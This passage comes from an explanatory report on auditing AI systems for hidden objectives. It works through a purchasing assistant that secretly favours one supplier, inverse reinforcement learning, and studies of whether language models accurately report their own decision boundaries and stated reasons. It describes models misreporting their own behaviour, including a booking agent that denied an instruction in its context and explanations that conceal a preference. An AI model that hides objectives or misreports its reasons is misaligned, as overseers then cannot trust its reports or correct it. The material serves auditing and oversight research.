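Some agents have ten or more types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, choosing the set with the largest total if there is a tie. It then adds just enough disadvantages to show why every advantage in the set is necessary. For A and B, the explanation gives the bonus, which outweighs the loss in quality. For A and C, it gives quality, which outweighs the higher price, and omits the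 bonus as unnecessary. So a foil like C can hide an objective even when the system has a correct record of every term and nobody is trying to conceal anything.

One of their experiments did uncover a priority they had not expected. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land safely. The agent receives a penalty for crashing and a bonus for landing. To make learning easier, it also receives extra rewards, called shaping rewards, for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The trained agents landed well. When the researchers asked why an agent near the pad fired its main engine rather than doing nothing, the explanation consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the crash penalty had hardly any influence. The same was generally true of its other decisions. Watching it land would not have shown this, because an agent driven mainly by the crash penalty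 would have landed too.

The separate values also have to describe what the agent will actually do. An earlier method, HRA, trains each Q-value as if its own type of reward were the only one that mattered. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. According to its values, it would later collect both some gold and the treasure if it stayed. It collected neither, because the same calculation led it to wait at every later step. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every Q-value assuming that the agent will next take the best overall action, and they prove that for small problems the separate values then converge to the correct ones.

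The method needs a designer to specify the types of reward before training. If the bonus for S had been one of them, the developers would have known about it. An assistant that learned to favour S from old purchase records would have no separate reward term for that preference. The preference might instead be spread through its estimate of quality, and a decomposition into quality and price would then attribute A's advantage to quality.

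### What the choices alone reveal

Without access to the terms, an auditor can still learn from what the assistant picks. Suppose she knows the weights on quality and price and suspects a bonus for S of unknown size b. A then scores 8 + b. The assistant chose A over B, which scores 10, so b must be more than 2. She then has it choose between A and F, a new offer from another supplier with quality 9 and price 6. F scores 12 and the assistant picks it, so b is less than 4. Five more offers with well-placed scores between those of B and F would cut the width of this range from 2 to about 0.06.

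The other foils reveal much less about b. Choosing A over C shows only that b is greater than −5. Choosing A over D shows that b is positive but not how large it is. Choosing A over E shows nothing about b, since b is on both sides of the comparison.

If she does not know the weights, the same two choices show that coming from S is worth more than one point of quality and less than two. She can't say more without a price comparison. She must also assume that every point of quality counts equally. If the assistant gives no weight to quality above 7, A and B are equally good and it might pick A by chance. D is a safer foil here because it has the same quality and price as A, so those cancel out whatever their weights are.

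Now suppose that S delivers in two days and all the other suppliers take five. An assistant with no bonus that values each day saved at 1 point would give every offer exactly the same lead over every other as before. So would one that mixes the two motives, as long as

b + 3v = 3

where v is the value of a day. The equation even allows b = −3 and v = 2, which describes an assistant that dislikes S but is in a great hurry. The auditor could collect thousands of choices without separating these possibilities, because S's offers are always the fast ones. D turns out not to have been a matched pair at all, since it arrived three days later than A.

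She needs a fast offer from a different supplier. Let G have the same quality and price as B but arrive in two days. A still beats G by 11 to 10 if the bonus alone explains A's win over B, but G wins by 13 to 11 if speed alone explains it. A win for G would not rule out a bonus, because G would also win if b were 1 and v were two-thirds. To rule out any bonus, she needs an offer from a different supplier that matches A in quality, price and delivery time.

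### The need for a hypothesis

These cases follow a rule. A foil can separate two objectives only if they rank it differently against the fact. For a suspected bonus of size b, the auditor needs an offer f from another supplier that is better than A by the declared standard, but by less than the bonus:

0 < R<sub>0</sub>(f) − R<sub>0</sub>(A) < b

Here R<sub>0</sub> is the declared score. B satisfies this with a difference of 2. C is worse than A on both objectives. F is better than A on both, but is still useful for distinguishing a bonus of 3 from one of 5.

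An auditor can't apply this rule without some idea of what to suspect, and she can't test everything. If each offer has 50 attributes, she could test them one at a time with 50 matched pairs. But those tests could miss an assistant that favours S only on large orders, and there are 1,225 combinations of two attributes.

The auditor can start from a weaker suspicion, that the declared objective is incomplete. The choice of A over B contradicts "2 × quality − price", whatever the reason for it. This requires a declared objective precise enough to contradict. "Recommend the best overall value", for example, would allow either offer. A contradiction also shows only that something else is affecting the choice, so the auditor still needs candidates for what it might be.

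### Why many objectives fit the same behaviour

The task of working out a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out its basic difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Their theorem describes this set exactly. Suppose an agent follows a policy π, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The policy is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

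(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0

R lists the reward in each state. P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The condition means the agent could never do better by taking a once and then returning to its policy.

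Every line of this condition compares an action the agent took with one it could have taken, so the evidence about the agent's reward consists of facts and foils. For a single purchase, the condition requires only that the chosen offer score at least as high as each rejected one. The auditor used this requirement to find her limits on b.

A whole region of possible rewards usually satisfies inequalities of this kind. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward makes every choice equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This produces a single answer, but the observed behaviour is equally consistent with the other rewards in the region.

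Agents that plan ahead create a further ambiguity. Adding a reward for reaching a certain state and subtracting an equivalent amount when the agent leaves it doesn't change which actions are best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a single expert's behaviour identifies rewards for actions only up to changes of this type, however much data there is.

### More varied menus

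Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that much of the ambiguity comes from watching an agent in only one environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that maze, but moving the walls tells them apart. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The new layout reveals the role of y, just as the fast offer from another supplier reveals the role of S.

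An experimenter who can design any environment needs few of them to learn how an agent values each state. Amin and Singh first pair up the states and let the agent choose within each pair, repeating this with the chosen states to halve the number of candidates for the best state each time. They find the worst state in the same way. Then they offer the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until it switches. The odds at that point give the state's value on a scale from worst to best. Because one environment can test many states at once, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The proof assumes that the agent always chooses optimally, and few experimenters have such complete control over the environment.

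Later papers address which environments are worth adding. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two are typically enough, provided they differ in suitable ways and the agent chooses with a certain kind of randomness. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether a set of environments is enough, including when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as the assistant's score is. According to *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), what an environment can reveal depends on how its available options differ in their features. In the purchasing case, supplier and speed never vary separately in menus where S's offers are the fast ones, so adding a menu that contains G can separate their effects but adding more menus of the same kind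 cannot.

### Limits on plausible objectives

Varied menus are not enough if the auditor also doesn't know how the system turns its objective into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a pair (p, R). R is its reward and p is its planner, the process that turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy

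π = p(R)

For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. So if we know nothing about the planner, we cannot rule out any reward by observing behaviour.

The purchasing assistant might maximise 2 × quality − price, plus 3 if the offer is from S. It would make the same choices if its score were the negative of this and its planner always picked the lowest, or if it wanted only value for money but overrated the quality of everything from S by 1.5 points. No menu of offers could distinguish these three descriptions. The difference between the first and the third matters to an auditor, because the first is a hidden objective and the third is an honest mistake.

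Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest description does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as the original, since flipping both signs takes only a few more instructions. Three degenerate pairs are also close to the simplest possible. The first has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it, the second has a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does, and the third reverses the signs of the second. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly.

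The paper also argues that a reasonable account of a human is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every bias in detail. This argument is informal and may not apply to a simple scoring program, whose true description is short. But the reversed pair would be just as short, so simplicity still could not identify the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People do it constantly and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason. An auditor can state her own assumptions, for example that the assistant picks the offer it scores highest, that the score is a weighted sum of a few features, and that the assistant does not prefer worse quality or higher prices. If she also assumes that evidence can correct the assistant's mistakes, she could distinguish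 a mistake about S's quality from a bonus by including a reliable inspection report in both offers.

If these assumptions are wrong, her conclusions may be too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much error of this kind various models of behaviour can tolerate. It concludes that completely eliminating either the ambiguity or the error will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A matched pair needs fewer assumptions than an estimate of the weights does.

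Researchers have begun to apply such methods to language models. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compare a model trained to avoid toxic text with the version before that training. Both continue the same prompts, and the method looks for a reward that would favour the trained model's continuations. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, and that the probability of preferring text o<sup>+</sup> to o<sup>−</sup> is

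P(o<sup>+</sup> preferred to o<sup>−</sup>) = σ(α θ · [φ(o<sup>+</sup>) − φ(o<sup>−</sup>)])

where θ contains the weights, α is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. The method keeps a distribution over possible weights instead of settling on one set, and the distribution became narrower in each of five rounds of data.

Bou and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward. So an inferred reward can fit a set of comparisons and still lead to quite different behaviour when used to train a model.

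However, a narrower distribution is not always more accurate. The method treats uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. If two features always occur together, as speed and S did, the data determine only their combined effect, and this approximation tends to make each weight look more certain than it is.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out a trained model's response from several by its earlier version, and uses the network's score as the inferred reward. In five tests, the score's rankings of responses correlated at 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward's rankings. The paper then splits the score into features, without any built-in reward terms, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses internal states as sums of a few recurring features. For a model that had learned to write too much, this method found 22 suspicious features,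 including ones for padding and for repeating a point in other words.

Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour to decide which features are suspicious, and they acknowledge that this limits the method's use against behaviour nobody has anticipated. The auditor still has to supply a hypothesis about what the bad behaviour is. Both methods also use the model's earlier version as the foil, so an objective that was present before the training would largely cancel out, as the bonus did between A and E.

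### Choosing the next comparison

An auditor with several candidate objectives and a limited number of tests should choose the tests that separate the candidates fastest. Amin and Singh's rule is to pick the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining candidate rewards, whatever the agent does there. They tried it on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The experimenter could only move walls. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the estimated value of any square averaged 0.27. When mazes were chosen at random instead, the better of two methods still had an error of 0.97, a level the selective rule had reached after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the lowest error was more than 5.

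The agent in those simulations never made mistakes. When choices are partly random, some ways of selecting questions go wrong. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, study robots that learn what a person wants by asking which of two movements is better. A popular rule, volume removal, can lead a robot to ask whether someone prefers a speed of 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could answer reliably. They prove that the rule even rates a choice between two identical options as a perfect question. Their alternative is to maximise the expected information gain:

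I = H(q | Q) − E<sub>ω</sub>[H(q | ω, Q)]

Q is the set of options, q the choice, and ω a hypothesis about what the chooser wants. H measures uncertainty in bits, and E<sub>ω</sub> is the average over the hypotheses. The formula favours questions whose answers are hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if we knew which hypothesis was true. In simulations and tests with people, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that robots learned faster when questions were chosen this way than when they were chosen by volume removal.

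An auditor can use the same formula with the roles changed, so that she asks and the assistant chooses. Suppose she considers three hypotheses equally likely: the assistant counts only quality and price, those plus a bonus of 3 for S, or those plus 1 point for each day saved. She has one more offer, H, from another supplier, with quality 7, price 5 and delivery in two days. Offers B, C and D take five days. If two offers tie, the assistant picks one at random.

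| Offers shown | Choice if only quality and price matter | Choice with a bonus for S | Choice with a taste for speed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | A | A | A | 0 |
| A, D | A or D | A | A | 0.32 |
| A, B | B | A | A | 0.92 |
| A, G | G | A | G | 0.92 |
| A, B, H | B | A | H | 1.58 |

The menu with B and H separates all three hypotheses in a single choice, which neither foil could do alone. D is a worse foil than B because an assistant with no favourites would still pick A half the time, so the auditor would have to repeat the test, swapping the order of the offers, to get meaningful evidence. But repeated tests with D would reveal a bonus of 1, which B would miss, so the best foil depends on how large a bonus she expects.

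Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop: when even the best remaining question would not provide enough information to justify asking it. Both the rule and the gains in the table take the list of hypotheses as given. If the assistant favours offers with long cover letters, and that hypothesis is not on the list, the auditor may get a clear answer from A, B and H and still draw the wrong conclusion.

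## Whether language models can report their own decision boundaries

An auditor who tests objectives by comparison needs a new run for every foil. She could skip most of those runs if the assistant could tell her where its decision boundary lies. In the worked example, she could calculate the hidden bonus from the price at which the assistant said it would switch to B, but only because the invented assistant stated that price correctly.

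Researchers can test whether a model can report its own decision boundary by having it make a decision, then asking how the input would have to change for it to decide otherwise. They then give the changed input to the same model to check whether its decision changes. They do this in a new conversation because the model's first answer, if still in context, may influence the second. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, adds that a model can respond differently to identical inputs on different runs, so a single run does not settle whether an explanation is faithful.

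### Validity and minimality

A changed input is valid if it makes the model switch to the other answer, and minimal if no smaller change would have done so. A lender who says "I would have refused the loan if you had no job, no savings and heavy debts" is probably telling the truth, but nearly every lender would do the same, so the applicant learns nothing about this lender's cutoff.

Mayne and colleagues measure the size of a change with Gower's distance. For inputs with p numerical features, it is

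d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ<sub>k</sub> |z<sub>k</sub> − z′<sub>k</sub>| / r<sub>k</sub>

where z is the original input, z′ is the changed one, and r<sub>k</sub> is the range of values that feature k can take. The distance is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for inputs at opposite extremes on every feature. The excess distance of a valid answer is the amount by which it overshoots:

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

where z* is the nearest input that makes the model switch.

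Suppose a model predicts that a 25-year-old with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000, and the nearest input for which it predicts "more" is a 28-year-old with the same degree. Age and education are the only features, and ages run from 17 to 96. Dividing the age difference by the range and averaging over the two features gives a distance to the boundary of (3/79)/2, or about 0.02. If the model gives a 45-year-old with the same degree as an example for which it would predict "more", and this is correct, the distance is 0.13 and the excess distance is 0.11. If it gives a 27-year-old instead, the change is small but invalid, because the model still predicts "less" at that age.

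### Seven models on three datasets

Finding z* requires the model's answer for every possible input, so Mayne and colleagues used small artificial datasets. These contained the 1,920 combinations of age and education, 1,600 houses (described by floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors) and 1,936 patients (described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol). The models predicted whether each house cost more than $1.5 million and whether each patient had heart disease. The researchers compared each model only with itself, so its predictions did not need to be correct.

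The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. After each prediction, they asked the model either for any change to the input that would have produced the other answer or for the smallest such change. The prompt for the smallest change also explained how to calculate Gower's distance. The table gives averages over the seven models, with excess distance counted only for valid answers.

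| Dataset | Any change: valid | Any change: excess distance | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When asked for any change that would alter their decision, the models nearly always gave a valid answer, but it was far beyond the boundary. All of o3's answers were valid, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually stopped short of the boundary. Averaged over models and datasets, they found an exact minimal change in 2.9% of cases with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second, and no model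 exceeded 32% on any dataset.

The pattern persisted when the researchers made the models' outputs more random. It also held for Llama on house prices under three other measures of distance and 20 rewordings of each prompt. Models that were better at other tasks were not clearly better at this one.

### The search for a cause

An unstable decision boundary does not seem to explain Llama's invalid answers. When Mayne and colleagues had Llama answer 50 differently worded versions of the income question, its predictions varied only within a narrow band, and 91.4% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under all 50 versions.

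Difficulty working out which change is smallest may also have held back the models that do not reason before answering, but it does not seem to explain o3's failures. In a separate test, the models had to pick which of four alternatives was closest to a given house by Gower's distance, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The models that do not reason before answering were right in 58% to 72% of trials. The reasoning models were right in 98% to 100%, and o3 made no mistakes. Yet when asked for the smallest change, o3 gave a valid answer for only 40% of the houses and an exactly minimal one for only 24%.

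The models did not seem to try to predict their own behaviour. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before answering the house questions. In these samples, the model discussed what makes houses expensive in general but never tried to predict what it would say about the revised house. The researchers then gave it a six-step procedure that told it to imagine seeing each candidate in a new conversation and predict its answer. The model now predicted its own answers, but it was often wrong. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, while excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

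Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives models no incentive to learn their own decision boundaries, because it rewards them for knowing about the world and solving problems, but not for predicting what they would say in another conversation. The results fit this explanation, though the evidence about self-prediction comes from one model and one dataset.

### Using the answers as a starting point

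In the purchasing example, A costs 6 and the assistant switches to B once A's price passes 7. Without a bonus it would switch at 4, so the bonus is 3. If the assistant were like the seven models, it might correctly say that it would have chosen B if A had cost 12, but an auditor who mistook 12 for the switching price would calculate a bonus of 8. If pressed for the smallest change that would make it switch, the assistant might wrongly say that a price of 6.2 would be enough, which would make the bonus look like 2.2.

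The distant answer is the more useful of the two because it gives the auditor a starting point for her search. She already knows that the assistant chooses A at 6, and she can confirm with one rerun that it chooses B at 12. She then tries 9, and keeps halving whichever interval contains the switch. Seven reruns, starting with the one at 9, locate the switching price to within 0.05. If the assistant had changed several features at once, the same procedure would find a point on the boundary, though perhaps not the nearest one. In both cases the evidence comes from the reruns, and search methods such as MiCE reach the boundary without using the model's self-reports.

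### Tests on other models

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary text. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to try to change their own classifications. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and most edits stayed close to the original. However, the researchers could not measure excess distance, because nobody can list every possible film review. A model can also succeed by knowing about reviews in general rather than about itself, since replacing "terrible" with "great" would change almost any model's verdict on a review.

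In one condition, the models first identified what had decided their answer and then edited those parts. Their edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as evidence, but they were no more reliable at changing the models' answers, and often less. An overseer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) is the closest test of recent models. It ranks 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether a given edit to the prompt would change their answer. A model whose answers change in only 5% of cases could score 95% by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore measure skill as the improvement over a rule that uses only how often each outcome occurs.

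Current models did better than such rules but were far from perfect. In one example, the researchers inserted a short misleading statement into a maths problem. GPT-5.5's answer changed from the correct 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models said no when asked separately whether the edit would change their answer. Some smaller models showed more skill on questions of this kind than several stronger ones. In another of the nine tasks, a model has to write an edit that would change its answer, as in Mayne and colleagues' work, but the score reflects only whether the edit works, so it doesn't show whether recent models can find the smallest change.

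### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Counterfactual simulatability is a less demanding standard for explanations. Under this standard, an explanation is good if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs, even if it doesn't say exactly where the boundary is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that models' explanations of themselves meet this standard. Harry Mayne also led the earlier study.

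They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets covering health, business and ethics. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar case, which on most of the datasets was a real record differing in at most two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure of success is the normalized simulatability gain:

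NSG = (Acc<sub>with</sub> − Acc<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − Acc<sub>without</sub>)

where Acc is the proportion of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, so the gain is 0.3.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models sometimes answered the same question differently, but this inconsistency explained only a minority of the remaining error in the two models the researchers checked.

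The two studies are compatible. A model may explain a prediction of heart disease by citing the patient's age and chest pain. An observer can then expect a different answer for a young patient without pain, even if the model cannot report the age at which its answer would change. A similar explanation could help an auditor of the purchasing assistant show that the supplier's name matters, but it would be a poor basis for calculating how much.

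Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues define as all five predictors getting the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes to create a foil case, it chose to swerve, which revealed a preference that its stated principle had hidden.

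The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. If so, this knowledge accounts for a small part of the benefit, since the other models' explanations were nearly as useful.

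### Training models to describe their own rules

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment closest to the purchasing assistant in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One character, Macbeth, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of the five attributes, and trained the models on 50 of each character's choices. The weights never appeared in the training data.

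The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without this training could not guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. So the models could describe preferences they had acquired only from examples. The purchasing assistant might have acquired its bias in a similar way, from old records.

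Next, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found in people is about 0.80. However, the design is limited as a test for audits because the models had no reason to hide any attributes. The researchers also listed the attributes for them, whereas an auditor would have to think of asking about the supplier.

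*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by rewarding it when its description of its behaviour matches what it does. Llama-3.1-8B wrote short rules saying which requests it would refuse and which it would fulfil. To test each rule, a Gemini model wrote one request that Llama should refuse under the rule and one that it should fulfil. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests that its rules implied it would refuse. After training on the explanations, it refused 92%, and it still fulfilled 99% of those that its rules implied it would fulfil. In another experiment, the model learned to imitate flips of biased coins and then had to state each coin's bias. For coins left out of the consistency training, the R² between the stated bias and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

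The method has two weaknesses that bear on hidden objectives. Without extra rewards and judges, the model tended to give rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour. The training also needs examples from both sides of the boundary. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so rarely that a vague rule scored as well as a precise one. An assistant that favours S only when S's offer is slightly worse would pose the same problem if its training contained few such offers. Pres and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions stay accurate for adversarial requests.

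Both studies used narrow tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead collected unexpected behaviour from a wide range of conversations and used an AI agent to find edits that would change that behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, using about 37,000 and 40,000 examples respectively.

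The training carried over to situations it had not covered. In one test, a user described a dispute and gave an opinion on who was in the wrong, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, the smaller model always said yes. After training, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model always said no before training, and afterwards it said yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference.

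Claude Opus 4.8, an outsider reading the same conversations, did about as well as the trained models on most of the tests. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. They found no sign of privileged self-knowledge, although they report that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find some with the same two models on a narrower task. Zeng and colleagues likewise improved three model families with training but could not attribute the gains to introspection. If an outsider can learn to predict a model as well as the model predicts itself, an overseer may be able to train a separate system to do so instead of relying on the suspect model's own reports.

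Training models to give open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because their specific, confident claims about edits were often wrong.

### Not knowing and misreporting

When a model's stated boundary differs from its actual one, the model may lack accurate information about the boundary, or it may have the information and say something else. The test cannot distinguish these cases. Ignorance is the more likely explanation for the errors about house prices, since the models had nothing to hide and the one whose reasoning the researchers read never considered its own behaviour. Ignorance does not explain why the booking agent denied its instruction to use American Airlines, because that instruction was in its context. But these judgements depend on what the experimenters knew about each model's situation, and an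 auditor may know less.

If models were concealing social bias, their misleading explanations should cluster around sensitive attributes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that explanations of income predictions were more likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. They conclude that most of the errors came from difficulty in describing complicated judgements. They leave open whether explanations that are fairly accurate in ordinary settings would remain so if a model had a reason to mislead.

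An auditor could look for a similar pattern in the purchasing assistant by asking for its switching price in many pairs of offers. If its answers are accurate for every pair except those that include S, concealment becomes more plausible but not certain, because an assistant that learned its preference from old records might be able to report how it weighs price and quality but not how it weighs the supplier. In either case, she could find the true switching price from the reruns, but not why the assistant got it wrong.

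## Whether a model's stated reason for rejecting an option affects its choice

An auditor can also test the purchasing assistant's stated reasons by rerunning it. Suppose she asks what was wrong with supplier B's offer, and the assistant replies that it rejected B because the offer has no delivery guarantee. She can read the offer to check whether the guarantee is missing. To check whether that affects the recommendation, she can add a guarantee to the offer and ask again in a new conversation. The assistant only has to name something that counted against B, whereas the models that Mayne and colleagues tested had to say how large a change would reverse their decisions.

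### Adding the missing fact

Rastogi ran this test on six open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Each question came with short profiles of four or six candidates. The model picked one, then said which candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi took a sentence stating the missing fact from another candidate's profile, changed its subject, and asked the question again under five conditions:

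- with nothing changed;
- with the missing fact added to the rejected candidate's profile;
- with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length added to that profile instead;
- with the missing fact added to the profile of a third candidate, which the model had not mentioned and which also lacked it;
- with the irrelevant sentence added to the third candidate's profile.

Adding an irrelevant sentence tests whether an edit's content matters, since a model might switch to a candidate merely because its profile is longer. Editing the third candidate's profile tests whether the edit's location matters. When nothing was changed, the models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 items, so any switch in the other conditions came from the edit.

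A model's stated reason for rejecting an option can affect its choice without being a good reason. In the film example, Llama's stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that its profile did not mention the director's death. Llama switched to that film when a date of death was added to its profile, but not when the same date was added to the profile of *The Subterraneans*, which Llama had not mentioned. The new choice was no better than the old one, because the question was about two other films.

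Every repeated question began a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier choice or complaint. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then choose again, in some cases after advice. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer, but in only 13.1% when they left it visible. An auditor who adds the guarantee and continues the old conversation may therefore see the assistant stick to A only because it has already said A.

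### What moved the choice

Rastogi tested two sets of three models with four candidates per question, and the first set again with six. The table compares the edits in pairs. In the top left cell, for example, the missing fact made the model switch to the rejected candidate on 25 items where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened on 7. Bold marks the differences that remained significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

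| Edits compared | First three models, four candidates | Other three models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | **25 to 7** | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the third candidate | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | **22 to 5** |
| Missing fact at the rejected or the third candidate | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | **51 to 25** |
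| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or the third candidate | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | **36 to 9** |

The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). This is the best evidence in the study that the stated reasons matter, and it remains significant if any one of the three models is left out. The other two tests at the rejected candidate show effects in the same direction, but neither is significant after the correction, so neither clearly replicates the result. The effect is also small in absolute terms, since the two edits had the same result in nearly 350 of about 380 items.

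The strongest effect was unrelated to the stated reason. With six candidates, adding the same irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile was four times as likely to make the model choose that candidate as adding it to the third candidate's profile was for the third candidate. This may be because the rejected candidate was the runner-up. Before any edit, the first three models gave the rejected candidate about twice the probability of the third, so a small change may have been enough to switch the choice. Rastogi could test this explanation properly in only one model, and the result was inconclusive.

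Suppose an assistant says it rejected B because B offered no guarantee, then switches to B when an auditor adds one. The switch alone doesn't confirm the stated reason, because B may have been so close to winning that an irrelevant sentence, such as one about its warehouse, would have changed the choice too. The auditor should also test the offer with such a sentence in place of the guarantee.

Even the comparison between the fact and the irrelevant sentence is imperfect, because the two sentences also differed in fluency. In the third of items where their fluency was closest, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. A new date of death could also change the right answer to a question about who died first, but in the test that gave the ratio of 3.57, the effect was larger on questions where this could not happen.

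Rastogi's first program for reading the models' answers recorded a film the model had just rejected as its choice in 17.1% of the answers that could be checked. Its scores would have produced six significant comparisons instead of four.

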